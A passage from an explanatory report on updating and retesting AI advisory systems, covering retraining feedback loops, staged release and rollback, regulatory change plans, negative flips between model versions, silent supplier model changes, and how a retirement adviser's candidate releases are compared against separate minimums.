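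The provider has to decide how much old data to keep, because the plentiful data from before the change are misleading and there are few data from after it. If the true correlation is now 0.3, an estimate from twelve monthly returns has a standard error of about 0.27, so it could easily come out near zero. After five years the standard error is still 0.12. Until enough data arrive, the service can calculate each recommendation under the old and new correlations and prefer portfolios that suit the client under both.

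To check a retrained model, the provider trains it on data up to a certain date and tests it on later data. Splitting the data at random would let the model learn from the period it is supposed to predict. The provider should also run the same test on the old model and a recalibrated version of it, because if the recalibrated version performs as well as the retrained model, retraining adds risk for no benefit.

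Recent data may also reflect the system's own advice. Suppose 10% of patients with a symptom would deteriorate at home, and a triage system sends everyone with that symptom to hospital, where treatment prevents four-fifths of those cases. The records then show a risk of 2%. A model retrained on these records learns the lower figure and starts to send patients home, where the risk is still 10%.

In finance, this feedback can prolong an error. Suppose 50% in stocks is right for a group of clients but the adviser recommends 60%. Four clients in five accept the recommendation and the fifth chooses 50%, so the average choice is 58%. If the provider treats clients' choices as the right answers, the retrained model recommends 58%, the next one recommends 56.4%, and after five rounds about a third of the error remains. Meanwhile, the 80% acceptance rate would look like 80% accuracy.

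The provider should record what the system advised and whether the person followed it, and train the model to predict what happens under each course of action. This still fails if everyone received the same advice, because the records then contain nothing about the alternative. Expert judgments made without seeing the system's recommendation are a safer source of correct answers, and the provider can keep a set of these judgments out of training and use it to test each new version.

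### Trial, gradual release and rollback

Pan and colleagues treat every change to a system's software or policy as a repair that the provider must document and retest. Some faults appear only with real requests, so the provider next runs the new version in parallel with the old one. Both versions receive each request, but clients see only the old version's answers, and the new version must not place orders or write to clients' records. Experts mostly need to review the requests on which the versions disagree. If their recommendations agree within the tolerance on 92% of 2,000 requests, experts review the other 160, plus a small sample of the agreements in case both versions are wrong.

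A parallel trial doesn't show how clients react, so the provider then gives the new version to a small share of them. It should keep each client on one version, because switching between versions may give the same client conflicting advice. With 100,000 requests a month, a 1% release handles about 33 a day. If the new version has a fault that affects one answer in 100, the provider must check about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes nine days and exposes about three clients to the fault. The provider can then extend the release to 5%, 25% and finally all clients, checking the results at each stage.

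A change in the law has to reach all clients at once, so gradual release is unsuitable. If a new limit applies from 1 January, trying it on 1% of clients first would leave the other 99% with the old limit after that date. The provider has to add the new entry beforehand, test it with the service's clock set forward, and have it take effect for everyone on 1 January.

When a provider rolls back a faulty release, engineers rerun the failed cases on the earlier version to confirm that it handles them, then identify the clients who received bad advice in the meantime. Rollback works well for a pipeline fault if the earlier version is still usable, but a supplier may have withdrawn the old language model, or the earlier software may be unable to read records that the new version wrote.

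Rollback fails less obviously when the earlier version contains expired facts. Suppose an update in late December includes both the new contribution limit and a faulty interface. In January, engineers notice the fault and restore the whole service to its early December version. The interface works again, but the service now gives every client last year's limit without showing an error message.

To prevent this, the provider versions the software, the model and the dated rules separately, so engineers can restore the old interface and keep the new rules. Engineers should run the dated fact tests on any restored version before sending clients to it. If it fails and there is no time for a proper fix, the service can withhold the affected advice.

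### Agreeing changes in advance

Retesting takes longer if a regulator must approve each change. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a developer submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to assess;
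- a protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how one change may affect another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new marketing submission, as long as it follows the protocol. If a retrained model misses the agreed criteria, the developer should not release it and should record the failure. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so such a plan could not turn a triage tool authorised for adults into one for children. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new submission.

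The arrangement suits periodic recalibration or retraining on new data, where the developer can describe the change and the test beforehand. It is harder to apply when an outside supplier replaces a language model, because the developer may not know what has changed. Although an investment adviser is not a medical device, its provider could write the same three parts for its own compliance staff. The plan might let engineers multiply the odds in the adviser's forecasts by a factor from 0.8 to 1.25 if the correction passes a test on later cases. The factor of 0.58 in the recalibration example would fall outside that range and require a full review.

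## Deciding on a release when the requirements conflict

Before a provider releases a corrected version of its adviser, it has to decide whether that version is better than the one in service. This is harder because a gain in accuracy doesn't always improve consistency and resilience. Feng and colleagues call the three dimensions "mutually reinforcing", and some changes do help all three. For example, moving the retirement adviser's contribution limits from documents into a dated table in ordinary code keeps the figures current, identical on every run, and available when the document store is down.

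Other changes help a system meet one requirement but make it worse at meeting another. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that systems can be too rigid or too quick to react, which is a conflict between consistency and accuracy. They propose "calibrated sensitivity" but do not say how to calibrate it. Their claim is therefore true of particular changes, not of the requirements in general, and a provider has to check what each change makes worse.

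### Updates that correct some answers and break others

Suppose an update raises the share of suitable recommendations from 90% to 93%. (Both figures would fail the requirement sheet, but the arithmetic is the same at any level.) The update might correct 3% of cases and break none, or correct 7% and break 4%. In the second case, out of 1,000 clients, 70 get better advice than before, 40 get worse advice, 860 still get suitable advice and 30 still get unsuitable advice. The new version makes 70 errors in total, and 40 of them are new.

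A negative flip is a case that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The negative flip rate here is 4% of all cases, or 4.4% of the 900 that the old version answered correctly. Average accuracy alone is a poor guide to this rate, because when it rises from 90% to 93%, anywhere from 0% to 7% of all cases could have gone from right to wrong.

Some apparent flips are only variation between runs. If a system is right with probability 0.9 on every case, comparing two of its runs will show about 9% of cases going from right to wrong. The provider should therefore run the old version twice to see how many flips occur without any update.

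Early work on this problem dealt with people who use a system's advice every day. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned that a program predicts hospital readmissions well for elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions for them.

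In a test of this idea, paid online workers played a game in which they sorted 150 objects with an AI helper. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, with no gain or loss. The helper was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Compared with having no update, workers did better when the update added no new kinds of error, but worse when it did, because they had to learn the pattern again.

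This result applies best to nurses, grid operators and human advisers, who see many recommendations and often learn which were wrong. A client saving for retirement gets no such feedback, so she has not learned a pattern of errors that an update could change. She is harmed by bad advice itself, or by advice that contradicts what she heard last year. Users' continued trust does not show that an update was harmless. *Assessing Policy Updates*, a 2025 paper on how interfaces present updates, cites a finding that users often keep trusting a system after an update lowers its performance.

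Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce new errors by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old model had answered correctly. A small penalty prevented some new errors with little loss of overall accuracy, but a large one caused a greater loss. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff in image classifiers, where preserving accuracy on old categories can reduce accuracy on newly added ones.

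*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier research that required the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed maximum during training. A provider that rents its language model usually can't change the model's training, but it can use the same limit as a release test.

### How many answers language-model updates break

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 but failed 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, each of five updates lost 25% to 29% of the old version's correct answers, or 7% to 12% of all questions. The models answered MMLU-Pro without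 written reasoning and the old versions got most questions wrong, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. With the better of two warning signals, this recovered 29% to 40% of the lost answers in three tests. But the old model also gets some cases wrong that the new one gets right, so only one test, on 164 programming tasks, showed a clear net gain. This is not yet a dependable way to avoid flips, because they chose the signals after seeing the results and both signals require data from inside the model that many suppliers do not provide.

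Comparing single runs of two model versions can misidentify which questions the new version answers better or worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran two pairs of versions ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but accuracy improved on 11.0% of questions and fell on 10.3%. Physics got worse overall, as did law in the Qwen pair. In the Llama pair, a single-run comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions that Cacioli classified as changed, and 83 of the 329 it flagged did not meet his criterion.

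His criterion is lenient, however. In the Llama pair, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough to flag a question. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time, even without an update. The counts are therefore probably too high, but many of the changes were real, since the median change among the flagged questions was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

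Rolling back to the old version also makes some good answers bad. In the example of 1,000 clients, it would make 70 of the 930 suitable recommendations unsuitable again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. A rollback therefore needs the same comparison as an update.

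All of these models are small, and most of the studies use examination questions. The studies show that a better average can hide many new errors, but their error rates can't tell us how many new errors a large commercial model would introduce in financial advice.

### Changes that nobody announces

Providers can test only the updates they know about. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints at ten suppliers, for up to several months each, to see how often suppliers change models without notice (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They flagged a change when the average over 24 requests moved far more than usual.

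The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an adviser using one endpoint has about a one-in-five chance of a change during the three months for which its test results are supposed to hold. Rates differed widely between suppliers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. When asked for details, two suppliers declined and two did not reply.

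The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the working endpoints on a large model marketplace supplied the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this limit with a method that needs no access to the model's internals, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. A detected change may come from new hardware and leave the advice no worse, so neither method can replace tests of the advice itself.

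*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes compatibility gates, which block an update that fails set standards. A gate works if the provider chooses when to adopt a new version. If the supplier has already replaced the model behind the same address, a failed test can only alert the provider, who then has to switch models or withhold the affected advice.

The same paper cites a well-known fall in GPT-4's performance as evidence of silent change. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared two openly different versions. The case therefore shows that an update can break a service, but it doesn't show that the supplier concealed an update.

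### Fallbacks and stored answers

A fallback improves resilience, but often at some cost in accuracy. Suppose the main service is right 93% of the time and 1% of requests go to a fallback that is right 80% of the time. Average accuracy is then

0.99 × 93% + 0.01 × 80% = 92.87%.

The fall of 0.13 points is small, but if the service handles 100,000 requests a month, 1,000 go to the fallback and 200 of them get wrong advice, compared with 70 if the main service had answered. By the audit formula used earlier, auditors would need about 240,000 cases, more than two months of requests, to detect the fall in the average. They would need only about 34 to detect the difference between 93% and 80% if they sampled the fallback separately. The provider should therefore report accuracy for each degraded mode, along with the share of people it served, which can rise from 1% to nearly everyone on the day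 of a market crash.

Whether the fallback is better than refusing depends on how much harm wrong answers do. It gives 800 people right advice and 200 wrong advice, so it does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one. A client who can wait a day may be better off with a refusal. A nurse with an urgent patient cannot wait, though she can also rely on her own judgement.

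Stored answers create the opposite conflict. They always pass the same-day consistency test, but they become outdated as clients' circumstances change. If relevant facts change for 2% of clients each month and nothing triggers a new calculation, about 11% of the stored recommendations are out of date after six months.

Before each new release, the provider must decide what to do with the recommendations it has stored for existing clients. If it keeps them all, 70 in every 1,000 clients keep bad advice that the update would have corrected. If it discards them all, 40 in every 1,000 lose good advice. The provider can instead recalculate the stored recommendations before release and have experts review any that change by more than the tolerance. If a client's advice then changes, the provider should tell her that it corrected an error, because otherwise she may think that her circumstances or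 the market caused the change.

### Holding a recommendation steady

Advice can also change too often between releases because some inputs are noisy estimates. A change band keeps the old recommendation until a new calculation differs from it by more than a set amount. A persistence rule also requires the difference to last.

Suppose an adviser recalculates a client's stock share every month from estimates of market risk. The right share is 60% through month 3. In month 4, a lasting rise in risk lowers it to 50%. The band is five percentage points, and the persistence rule requires three consecutive calculations outside the band in the same direction. The figures are invented.

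| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right share (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Calculated share (%) | 60 | 62 | 53 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Advice with the band (%) | 60 | 60 | 53 | 61 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Advice with the band and persistence (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 51 | 51 |

A client with €100,000 who followed every calculation would change her portfolio seven times and move about €34,000 between stocks and other holdings. The band reduces this to three changes and €24,000, but she would still act on the false signal in month 2. The persistence rule reduces it to one change and €9,000.

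When the shift is real, the persistence rule can cost her money, because it leaves her with 60% in stocks in months 4 and 5, when 50% is right. If stocks fall by 20% in that time, she loses €2,000 more than she would with the right share. With the band alone, the extra loss would be only €400.

The rule takes much longer to change the advice after a small real shift. Suppose the calculations vary around the right share with a standard deviation of three points, independently each month. After a real shift of ten points, the rule changes the advice in a little over three months on average. After a shift of five points, each calculation has only a 50% chance of falling outside the band, and getting three in a row takes 14 months on average. Errors in market estimates tend to last for months, so in practice the rule will also react to more false signals than it would if the errors were independent.

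Neither rule should delay a change based on a known fact. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a household starts saving for a deposit on a home, and its portfolio should become safer until it reaches that goal. Once the client has confirmed such a plan, the service doesn't need to wait to see whether the change is noise. The same applies when a new tax rule takes effect. The service should also drop the old recommendation as soon as it falls outside the suitable range, however recently it changed. Within that range, keeping the advice steady reduces accuracy only a little, so the range is a better basis for the band than an arbitrary number of points.

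### Separate minimums or one score

A provider that settles these conflicts by averaging the three results can miss poor accuracy. An adviser that scores 99% for consistency, 99% for resilience and 72% for accuracy has the same average as one that scores 90% for each, but the first consistently gives bad advice to more than a quarter of its clients.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They also advise practitioners to look at the separate measures that matter for their own use.

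There is still a good case for a single score. Setting minimums already involves judging how much each failure matters, and a score makes that judgement explicit. If the provider can estimate the harm from each failure in euros, it can compare an outage with a wrong recommendation. Minimums can also reject a version that narrowly misses one limit but is far better on everything else. The more tests there are, the more likely a good version is to fail one by chance. If every available version, including the one in service, misses a minimum, the minimums do not show which version is least bad.

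For an advisory service, these advantages do not justify replacing the minimums. A score lets one client's gain offset another's loss, although both are entitled to suitable advice. It also depends on the provider's own estimates of harm, and the provider has a commercial interest in releasing the product. A score is still useful for choosing between versions that meet every minimum and for deciding which failed version to repair.

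### Two candidates for the retirement adviser

Suppose the retirement adviser's latest audit shows too many unsuitable recommendations, mostly for self-employed clients with irregular incomes. Engineers prepare two candidate releases. Version A uses a new language model that is better at interpreting these incomes. Version B keeps the old language model, asks self-employed clients more questions and uses a revised formula. It also reads interest rates from a copy on each server.

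The limits for the three main requirements come from the requirement sheet. The last row adds an illustrative limit on negative flips. All three versions received the same 400 audit cases, and the results are invented.

| Test | Limit | Current version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who receive a recommendation | at least 90% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Consistency: answers that differ by more than 5 points | 12 of 400 | 6 | **21, fails** | 5 |
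| Resilience: faults that lead to unmarked or missing advice | 0 of 1,500 | 0 | 0 | **60, fails** |
| Recovery within four hours | 2 of 2 drills | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy: unsuitable recommendations | 12 of 400 | **24, fails** | 6 | 10 |
| Suitable before, unsuitable now | 4 of 376 | not applicable | 3 | 2 |

The average success rate across consistency, resilience and accuracy is 97.5% for the current version, 97.8% for Version A and 97.4% for Version B. A provider that relied on this average would release Version A, but the differences are tiny and the average doesn't show why each version failed.

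Version A's failures occur in normal operation, and nothing marks the affected answers. At 100,000 requests a month, about 5,000 clients would get a stock share that could have differed by more than five points on another run. Version A would pass the test if the provider stored each client's first answer and returned it whenever she asked again, but her recommendation would still depend on which answer came first. Fixing the inconsistency requires finding out why the new model varies, or taking the median of several runs and testing again.

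All 60 of Version B's failures have the same cause. When the interest-rate feed returns an old rate with a success code, the server stamps the rate with the time it was copied, so it looks current. Engineers can store the rate's own date and withhold advice when that date is too old. This is a small change in ordinary code, and the tester can reproduce the fault at will.

The provider should therefore repair Version B and not release either candidate as it stands. The tester then repeats all 300 interest-rate faults, with no failures allowed, and a recovery drill. He also checks normal requests that use interest rates, because a faulty date check could withhold good advice and push the share of clients served below 90%. If Version B passes, the provider releases it gradually. If it fails again, engineers can remove the copied rates, go back to how the current version reads the feed, and test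 that combination.

Delaying the release also exposes clients to unsuitable advice, which the current version gives in 6% of cases and Version B in 2.5%. Leaving the current version open to everyone therefore means about 115 extra unsuitable recommendations a day. The provider can avoid most of them by following the response on the requirement sheet, which is to suspend advice for the affected group. Self-employed clients go to human advisers until the repaired version is ready.

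### When test results expire

The requirement sheet says test results expire after three months, or sooner if the model, documents, rules or tax law change. Pan and colleagues also call for retesting when a prompt or tool changes, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence can become outdated when a system's operating conditions or the data it receives in use change. A firm that starts serving clients over 60 has to retest the adviser even if the software has not changed.

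Few changes call for repeating every test. The table shows which tests each kind of change affects.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | repeated runs, rewordings, accuracy, negative flips, hostile inputs, and missing or wrong data | recovery drills for data feeds |
| Prompt | the same tests as for a new model, starting with the advice the prompt concerns | recovery drills, and faults that ordinary code handles |
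| Document or rule | dated fact tests, cases on both sides of the change, and accuracy on related questions | faults in unrelated data feeds |
| Data feed or tool | every fault for that source, a recovery drill, and normal advice that uses it | consistency and accuracy of advice that does not use it |
| Kind of client | accuracy, consistency and coverage for the new group | fault tests, unless the number of requests also rises |

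A prompt needs almost as much testing as a model because one added sentence can affect every answer. For example, a system told to be brief might leave out the warning that a price is old.

If the model and the prompt both change, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing the new model with the old prompt, then the old model with the new prompt, and finally the new model with the new prompt. If only the last combination fails, the failure comes from how the new model and new prompt work together.

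*AI Assurance* also recommends running regression tests continuously, since a supplier may change a model without notice. The provider could run the retirement adviser on 50 fixed cases every day, several times each, and compare the results with their usual variation. If the results fall outside that variation and the provider has changed nothing, it should treat the service as having a new language model and repeat the tests in the first row.
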